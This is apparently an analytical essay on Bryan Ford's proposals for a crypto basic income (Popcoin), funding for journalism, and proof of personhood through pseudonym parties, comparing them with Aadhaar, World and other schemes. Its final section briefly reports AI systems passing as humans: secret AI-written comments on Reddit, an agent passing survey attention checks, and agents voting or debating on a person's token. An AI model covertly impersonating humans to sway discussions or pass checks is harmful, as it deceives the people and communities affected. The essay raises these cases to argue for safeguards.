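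A universal basic income, which pays every citizen a regular sum whether or not they work, would treat people equally within a country or city, but Ford worries about people outside it. A generous payment gives them a reason to move in or fake residency, and existing residents may become more hostile to immigrants. In *Democratic Value and Money for Decentralized Digital Society* (2018), a companion draft, he adds that governments would have to keep deciding how much is enough, and he imagines a riding society insisting that every child has a basic right to a pony.

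### How a crypto-UBI would issue money

As an alternative, Ford proposes Popcoin, a currency with a built-in basic income. It would pay the same amount to every verified person in any country. The payment would buy more where living costs are low, so any incentive to move would be from rich places to poor ones.

Under the 2018 rule, all existing money loses one-fiftieth of its value each year. New money makes up exactly that fiftieth of the total, and every participant gets an equal share. Ford chose fifty years to match a working life, so that one generation's fortunes do not dominate the next. Zhang, Basescu and Ford (2020) turned the rule into an algorithm in *Economic Principles of PoPCoin, a Democratic Time-based Cryptocurrency*. If a person holds *x* coins, the yearly shrinkage is *α* and everyone receives *B* new coins, the new balance is

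*x*′ = (1 − *α*)*x* + *B*.

If each of *N* participants receives *B* coins a year and all balances shrink by a fraction *α* a year, the total supply settles at *BN*/*α*. With 100 people, a payment of one coin each and a shrinkage of 2 percent, the supply is 5,000 coins, or 50 per person on average. Each year the system removes 100 coins from existing balances and issues 100 new ones.

| Balance before | After shrinkage | After the payment | After 50 years without trade |
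|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| 50 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 500 | 490 | 491 | 214 |

People with more than the average lose a little each year, and people with less gain. Zhang and colleagues show that this puts an upper limit, though a very loose one, on monetary inequality after each payment. If one of the 100 people owned all 5,000 coins before a payment, she would have 4,901 afterwards and everyone else would have one. The gradual movement towards the average reduces inequality more than the limit does, but trade can outweigh it.

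The rule also favours people who join early. If membership doubles in a year, the algorithm doubles existing balances before applying the shrinkage, so a coin saved from the previous year becomes 1.96 coins while a newcomer receives one. In a community that grew from 1,000 to a million members in five years, a founder's saved coin would become about 900 coins. Ford acknowledges that this could look like a Ponzi scheme. He answers that anyone can calculate the remaining reward, which disappears as membership reaches its limit, and that a new currency needs some way to attract users. Still, the rule gives early members an advantage much like the one he criticizes in Bitcoin.

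### What the coin would be worth

Ford expects Popcoin to get its value from use, since issuing everyone an equal number of coins does not make them worth anything. People who want to trade in the coin must hold some of it, and since the supply is limited, it will have a price, though perhaps a low one. He points to local currencies of the 1930s, such as the one in the Austrian town of Wörgl, whose notes lost value unless holders regularly bought stamps for them. These currencies seemed to speed up local trade until monetary authorities stopped most of them. But residents had a reason to want Wörgl's notes because the town government accepted them for local taxes, whereas Popcoin would have no tax authority accepting it.

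Ford roughly estimated the income under the very favourable assumption that Popcoin had replaced all the cash and checking-account money in use in 2018. At 2 percent a year, a worldwide Popcoin would pay each person $96.50 annually, compared with a United Nations poverty line of $694. If only the United States used it, each American would receive $223, and if only India did, each Indian would receive $6.51. Ford admits that residents of rich countries might hardly notice the money. At a wage of $15 an hour, $223 replaces about 15 hours of work a year, which would free little time for town-hall meetings.

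A higher rate would not necessarily solve this. The payment per person is *α* times the value of all the money, divided by the population. Ford's table shows $482 worldwide at a rate of 10 percent, which assumes that people hold as much of the currency as before. The faster their money shrinks, the more reason they have to move their savings elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues recognize that the currency in effect taxes money but not property or investments, and that this limits both its value and its effect on inequality. They also expect wild price swings while the currency is new. *Universal Basic Income with Time-Decaying Currency* (2026) points out that ordinary cash trials cannot settle how people would respond, because the money in those trials does not lose value on a schedule.

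Experience suggests that the price is a serious obstacle. The brokerage eToro started GoodDollar in 2020 to give registered users a daily income in the project's own coin, and CoinDesk (2020) reported that a dollar-linked cryptocurrency would back each coin. According to an early count by The Borgen Project, 255,000 people had shared a little over $20,000, or about eight cents each, and only small businesses accepted the coin. GoodDollar now reports more than 640,000 users, but corporate supporters donate the returns that back the currency.

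World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, gives its WLD coin to people it has verified as unique. Blockworks notes in *World's killer consumer app might be UBI* that the coin's usefulness as a basic income depends on its price. Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *Worldcoin (WLD) Price Prediction* that WLD was trading near $0.32 in August 2026 after a long decline.

Digital basic incomes have paid larger sums when a state or a company supplied the value. The Marshall Islands pays every resident citizen about $200 a quarter, according to Ayan's *Marshall Islands Rolls Out Universal Basic Income With Crypto Payment Option*. Recipients can take it as a digital token, which the Stellar Development Foundation describes as a sovereign bond, but most have chosen bank transfers or checks. In New York, a Coinbase-funded pilot offered young people on low incomes $12,000 over five months in the cryptocurrency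 USDC, as Bloomberg's *Coinbase-Funded Basic Income Pilot Gives New Yorkers Free Crypto* (2025) reported. In both programs, the blockchain only delivers the money. Both also restrict payment to particular residents, so they keep the exclusion that Ford wanted a borderless currency to remove.

### Whether more money brings more participation

Even if someone funded an adequate income, Ford's argument would still depend on poorer people taking part less because they lack money, which the correlation he cites cannot establish. Akee, Copeland, Holbein and colleagues (2020) provide a better test in *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations*. After a casino opened on Eastern Cherokee land in North Carolina, the tribe began paying every member a regular share of the profits. The extra income did not change how often parents voted, but it made children from the poorer families more likely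 to vote as adults.

That result supports an economic layer in the long run, but it fits poorly with Ford's picture of a busy worker who would take part if she had the time. Money may affect participation more slowly, through children's upbringing and education. However, one community's experience is not conclusive, and voting takes much less time than the deliberation Ford has in mind. A larger income might still encourage that deliberation.

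### Paying for journalism

The economic layer is also meant to pay for the reporting that the information layer selects. Ford suggests that a crypto-UBI could reward people who produce information that users find useful, through either small payments from readers or a common fund. This would give news organizations an alternative to funding from advertisers and philanthropists.

A common fund suits investigative reporting better. People benefit when a newspaper exposes a corrupt official whether or not they read the story, so payments from readers alone will raise too little. By Ford's estimate for the United States, setting aside 5 percent of each $223 payment would raise about $3.6 billion a year, but only if the whole country used Popcoin as its money.

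The community would also have to decide who receives the money. If every member votes for favourite publications, the fund may reward the same crowd-pleasing material that advertising does. A randomly chosen panel, like the one Ford proposes for choosing news stories, could study the work more carefully before dividing the money. Ford does not say which method he prefers. Under either method, a publisher with enough fake members could direct the fund to itself.

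## Telling real people from fake ones: the base layer

The base layer is meant to stop a publisher from inventing members. Most systems try to do this by requiring people to identify themselves, which Ford considers a mistake.

### Identity, personhood and the four tests

Ford uses "identity" for the attributes that set people apart, such as name, nationality, birth date and qualifications. "Personhood" means only being one real human. A democracy has to count its members but treats them as equals, so it doesn't need the attributes that distinguish them. People can also lose their identity documents in a fire or a war without ceasing to be people. Ford therefore looks for proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to one real person who has no other account, without revealing who that person is.

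Ford sets four requirements for any proof that someone is a real person. It must be inclusive, so that people can take part whatever their wealth, nationality or education, and can start again after losing all their documents. It must be equal, so that nobody can buy extra votes. It must be secure, protecting members from theft and the community from fakes even when some officials are corrupt or some machines are compromised. And it must be private enough for people to speak and vote without surveillance or pressure.

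The tests conflict because an organization that knows more about its members can more easily catch someone registering twice. Ford's 2020 comparison shows how often the methods fail on privacy. He gives each method the benefit of the doubt, so "yes" means a good design could pass the test.

| Method | Inclusive | Equal | Secure | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID checks | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
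| Biometrics | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Self-sovereign identity (digital certificates that the holder shows selectively) | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Proof of work or stake | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes |
| Social trust networks | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Threshold verification (passing a set number of checks by other users) | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Pseudonym parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

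Ford graded his own proposal in this comparison, which he admits is subjective and unfair to designers who had other goals, so his reasons for the low marks matter more than the marks.

Proof of work and proof of stake don't require names, but they give influence in proportion to spending. People can also buy their way past ID checks. According to Ford's figures, when he wrote the essay a passport scan good enough for an online check cost $15 on the black market, a forged passport about $1,000, and a genuine one about $15,000. At $15 per scan, the operator with 10,000 fake accounts in the earlier example would pay $150,000, and probably less in bulk. Stricter checks would raise that price, but they would also shut out more refugees, homeless people and others without papers.

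In a trust network, people are asked to vouch that their friends have no second account. Ford objects that friends can confirm only what they have seen. For example, Anna's colleagues can confirm that she plays the piano if they have heard her, but they can't confirm that she never plays elsewhere. He also thinks nobody should ask friends to rule out a second account, since people have good reasons to keep separate personas for work, hobbies and private life.

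Some software tries to detect fake accounts by looking for a cluster of accounts with many links to one another and few to anyone else. This may catch one large attacker. But if 10,000 users each run two fakes and connect them to real acquaintances, the network gains 20,000 fakes that don't form a cluster. Threshold verification has a similar weakness. On BrightID, which verifies people at online parties, someone can attend one party under one name and a later party, with different guests, under another.

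### What Aadhaar's error rates measure

Biometrics look more promising because people cannot misplace them. India's Aadhaar programme uses fingerprints, irises and faces to give each resident one number. Its database holds 1.55 billion records, according to *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026). That is more than India's population, partly because the authority does not delete the records of people who have died.

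A phone compares its user's face with one stored template. Aadhaar has to compare each newcomer with everybody. If an iris scanner wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a search through a billion irises produces

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,000 false matches.

Combining traits solves much of this problem. If errors in the two eyes were independent, both eyes would match the same stranger once in 10 billion comparisons, so a billion comparisons would yield 0.1 false matches on average. But a system that requires several matches before raising an alarm is easier to cheat. Koner and colleagues describe people trying to enrol with toe prints or mixed fingerprints, which a search may fail to flag because the database contains nothing like them.

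Ford's essay cites estimated error rates for Aadhaar of 0.035 and 0.1 percent, and infers that hundreds of thousands of records might be duplicates. The lower rate is the share of submitted duplicates that the system misses. It would imply 420,000 duplicate records only if it were a share of all 1.2 billion records. Nadhamuni's *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems* reports a test in which the system missed 11 of about 32,000 duplicates. UIDAI (2012), the authority that runs Aadhaar, likewise says the system catches 99.965 percent of the duplicates submitted to it.

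The number of duplicates that slip through therefore depends on how many people try to enrol twice. UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* assumed that 0.5 percent of enrolments were duplicates. For 1.2 billion people, that makes 6 million attempts and, at a miss rate of 0.035 percent, about 2,100 missed duplicates. But the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India* (2018) records that the system had rejected 62.3 million enrolments as biometric duplicates, far more than UIDAI had assumed. At the same miss rate, about 22,000 duplicates would have slipped through. If the 0.1 percent is also a share of submitted duplicates, as UIDAI's later claim of 99.9 percent accuracy suggests, the number would be about 62,000.

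Ford's total of hundreds of thousands of duplicates was about right, although his rates do not support it. UIDAI had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*. Compared with the 62.3 million rejections, these cancellations suggest that the system missed about 0.8 percent of duplicates, over twenty times the official rate.

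That comparison is rough. Some of the duplicates may belong to children under five, who receive numbers without any biometric check, and UIDAI can cancel only the duplicates it finds. The 2012 test may also have been too easy, because UIDAI identified duplicates by comparing the results of its own matching systems, and a duplicate that all of them missed would probably not have been counted.

Newer software has not settled the matter. Koner and colleagues, some of whom work for UIDAI, tested a system on 220 million records. It missed 0.3 percent of adult duplicates when set to wrongly flag 0.5 percent of honest newcomers. UIDAI deployed a new AI-based matching platform in February 2026, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *The Invisible Shield* (2026). But Banerjee (2026), in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, points out that no outside body has had access to the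 live database to check its accuracy.

Aadhaar's failures on the other tests are easier to see. Manual work wears down fingerprints, and in three states about 2 million people a month went without food rations for Aadhaar-related reasons, according to a survey described in The Week's *Aadhaar leads to exclusion, denial of benefits* (2018). A single permanent number also lets a bank, a phone company and a tax office match their records. Banerjee reports that agents of the phone company Airtel used customers' fingerprint checks for SIM cards to open bank accounts without their consent. Cooking-gas subsidies then went into more than three million of these accounts. People also can't replace a leaked fingerprint the way they can a password.

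### How a pseudonym party works

Ford's alternative relies on a fact about bodies that needs no database: each person has only one, and it can be in only one place at a time. Ford, in *Personhood*, a list of his work on the subject, dates the first version of the idea to September 2006. A pseudonym party has five steps:

1. People gather in an enclosed space, such as a lobby or a fenced part of a park.
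2. At a deadline shared by every site, the organizers close the entrances.
3. Attendees leave one at a time, and an organizer scans one code from each person's phone or slip of paper. Nobody may go back in.
4. The organizers publish the list of codes. Attendees can look for their own code and compare the length of the list with the number of people they saw.
5. The codes serve as PoP tokens until the next event, when they expire.

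The shared deadline stops anyone from collecting tokens at two sites, and the closed doors stop them from re-entering to collect a second one at the same site. Expiry limits the damage from a lost or stolen token. It also removes people who have died from the roll, which Aadhaar does not do.

The tokens are random numbers, and attendees may wear masks. When someone uses a token on a website, cryptography turns it into a tag that is the same each time on that site but different on every other site. The site can detect when a token has already been used to open an account, but not whose token it is, and two sites cannot match their users by comparing tags. A person may keep several personas on a social network, but if all of them like the same post, the network counts only one like.

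Twenty people can watch the whole procedure themselves. Several hundred need the lobby and some cameras, and thousands need parallel exits and guards. People in other cities see none of this, and corrupt organizers could use deep fakes to pad the attendance or invent an entire event. Ford would therefore choose secret witnesses by lottery among volunteers, pay them modestly and assign each to a random site. The witnesses would identify themselves only afterwards, so dishonest organizers would have to bribe nearly every stranger who came.

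This works better the more often witnesses come. Suppose one event in five receives a witness who would notice a padded list. Organizers who cheat ten times in a row have about an 11 percent chance of going undetected (0.8 to the power of 10), but those who cheat once, just before an important vote, have an 80 percent chance. The lottery would need to cover most sites before such votes.

### Why Ford rejects small assigned groups

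Other projects also use simultaneous meetings but assign people to small groups that verify one another. Encointer sends groups of about four to random places, while Idena pairs people online. Ford argues that an attacker can hire people to stand in for fake identities, without needing one person for each fake.

Suppose an attacker controls 10 percent of the identities in a system of pairs, and each identity must attend half of its meetings to stay verified. The attendance rule alone means that one hired person can maintain two fakes. In a tenth of the meetings, moreover, a fake meets another fake, and the attacker can simply report that both came. If *a* is the required attendance, *p* the attacker's share of identities and *g* the group size, Ford's reasoning gives

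hired people per fake = *a* × (1 − *p*^(*g*−1)) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45.

An attacker therefore needs to hire about 450 people per round for a thousand fakes. If each identity earns a basic income, the attacker can pay every hired person one full income and still have more than half the money left to spend on more fakes. As the attacker's share grows, more meetings consist entirely of fakes, which makes each new fake cheaper.

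A careful attacker could do better than Ford calculates. Meetings attended only by fakes count towards the attendance rule, so a fake for whom these make up 10 percent of meetings needs a hired person at only another 40 percent. An attacker with half of all identities would need to hire almost no one.

Larger groups weaken this part of the attack. In a group of four, the chance that a fake's three companions are all fakes is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. (Ford's footnote misprints it as 0.01 percent.) The number of hired people per fake then rises from 0.45 to almost 0.5, so nearly all the remaining advantage comes from the attendance rule. Encointer could reduce this advantage by requiring better attendance, but would then exclude more honest people who fall ill or have to work. Pseudonym parties avoid this choice because no identity carries over from one event to the next, so a thousand tokens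 always require a thousand people.

Ford concludes that small-group systems may eventually fall to such attackers unless honest membership grows faster. For an attacker who wants money, whether the attack is worthwhile depends on how much each identity earns. Ford estimates that a worldwide Popcoin would provide $96.50 a year, or about $8 per round if meetings are monthly. At that rate, the attack is profitable if hired people cost less than about $18 each, which is plausible in much of the world. An attacker who wants political control might accept a loss.

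### Missed events, travel, hired attendees and scale

Anyone who misses a pseudonym party has no vote until the next one. Ford argues that this is no worse than missing an in-person election, and that organizers can vary the hour. Someone on duty during the event could also register in advance and let the organizers track their location, to prove that they were not collecting a token elsewhere. They would have less privacy than people who attend. In a liquid democracy, a respected delegate who misses an event would lose only her own vote and keep those delegated to her.

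Some people find it harder to travel than others, so in *Digital Personhood*, Ford (2022) suggests holding events in many places where people already gather, including festivals, aid distributions and hospital atriums. That would help patients and people with limited mobility, but not those confined to bed at home. Prisoners and people living under constant surveillance would also be left out, and Ford doubts that any method could give them a token they could use freely. His inclusion test covers "nearly every living, able-bodied person" and allows a person's participation to end if they become permanently incapacitated. Many electoral rolls are more inclusive than this, so the "yes" for inclusion in his table is too favourable.

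Here too, a rich buyer could pay a thousand people to attend and hand over their tokens. The roll would still be accurate, but the buyer would hold a thousand votes. Ford again proposes fake credentials, which require private booths.

The booths make it much harder to hold large events. If a scan takes five seconds, two exits can clear 1,000 people in about 42 minutes. If each person spends two minutes in a booth, the same event needs 34 booths to finish within an hour. A country with 10 million participants would need 10,000 such sites and 340,000 booths, all in use at once. Ordinary elections serve as many people with far fewer booths because voters arrive throughout the day. Attendees at a pseudonym party could wait longer behind closed doors, but that would take up more of the free time that Ford wants to protect. His group at EPFL had students build prototypes in 2020 and 2021, but that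 work was far smaller than a test at this scale.

### Where electoral rolls already exist

Most democracies already have a list of voters, so proof of personhood is mostly not a missing foundation for national elections. Ford's own voting research assumes an official roll, and his tokens could not replace one. The tokens are anonymous and anyone may attend the events where they are handed out, so they cannot be used to distinguish a resident of Geneva from a visitor who came for the day.

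Ford's argument depends on the borderless online communities that no government roll covers. A token would add something new there because it could give each member one vote, including people with no citizenship, without asking a state to vouch for them.

But even these communities need to decide who belongs. If a forum with 50,000 members lets every token holder vote, 100,000 strangers can join for an afternoon and outvote them. The base layer would not prevent this, because the strangers are all real people with one vote each. The forum would need a further rule, such as a minimum period of membership, and somebody with the authority to set it.

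### AI participants and newer proofs

AI has strengthened the case for some proof of this kind. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and its members learned of the experiment only when moderators announced it in April 2025. The political scientist Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8 percent of the attention checks in his tests of online surveys. These experiments suggest that checking the quality of what someone writes can no longer establish that the writer is human, though they don't measure how much of an ordinary forum or survey is already fake.

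World scans people's irises with a device that photographs their eyes, converts the image into a code and compares the code with earlier ones. Users can then prove to a website that they are unique without giving a name. The company splits the codes among several organizations so that none holds a complete set. One visit can be enough for years, and World has enrolled millions of people without gathering them at the same time. Its users still have to trust the scanning device and the company behind it. If someone sells an account, the buyer may also keep it for a long time, whereas a PoP token lasts only until the next party.

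*Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a broader approach in which governments or other trusted bodies each issue one credential per person. As with Ford's tokens, cryptography would give the holder a different pseudonym on each website. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers so that none controls access to the internet. But one person could then hold three accounts on a site that accepts three issuers. That limit is strict enough to hold back spammers, who might otherwise open 10,000 accounts each, but too loose for a close vote.

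Government wallets, which store official documents on a phone, benefit from existing registries and offices. Banerjee notes that the European Union is designing its wallet so that two organizations cannot easily tell they are dealing with the same person. This weakens Ford's claim that identity certificates must fail on privacy, but it does not help people who lack official documents.

In-person schemes have had much smaller trials. Encointer has held its meetings in Zurich, where participants earn a local currency called the Leu. Such trials can show whether people will turn up, but a small local currency gives attackers little reason to try the takeover Ford predicts.

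All these methods, including pseudonym parties, show that a person exists but not that the person is the one acting. Someone can collect a token at one of these parties and give it to an AI agent that reads the proposals, writes comments and votes. Voting remains equal because the agent has only its owner's one vote. Discussion is more vulnerable, since one agent can post hundreds of comments unless the forum limits comments per token. On a randomly chosen panel that meets online, a member could let an agent use her valid token to take part in the entire debate for her.
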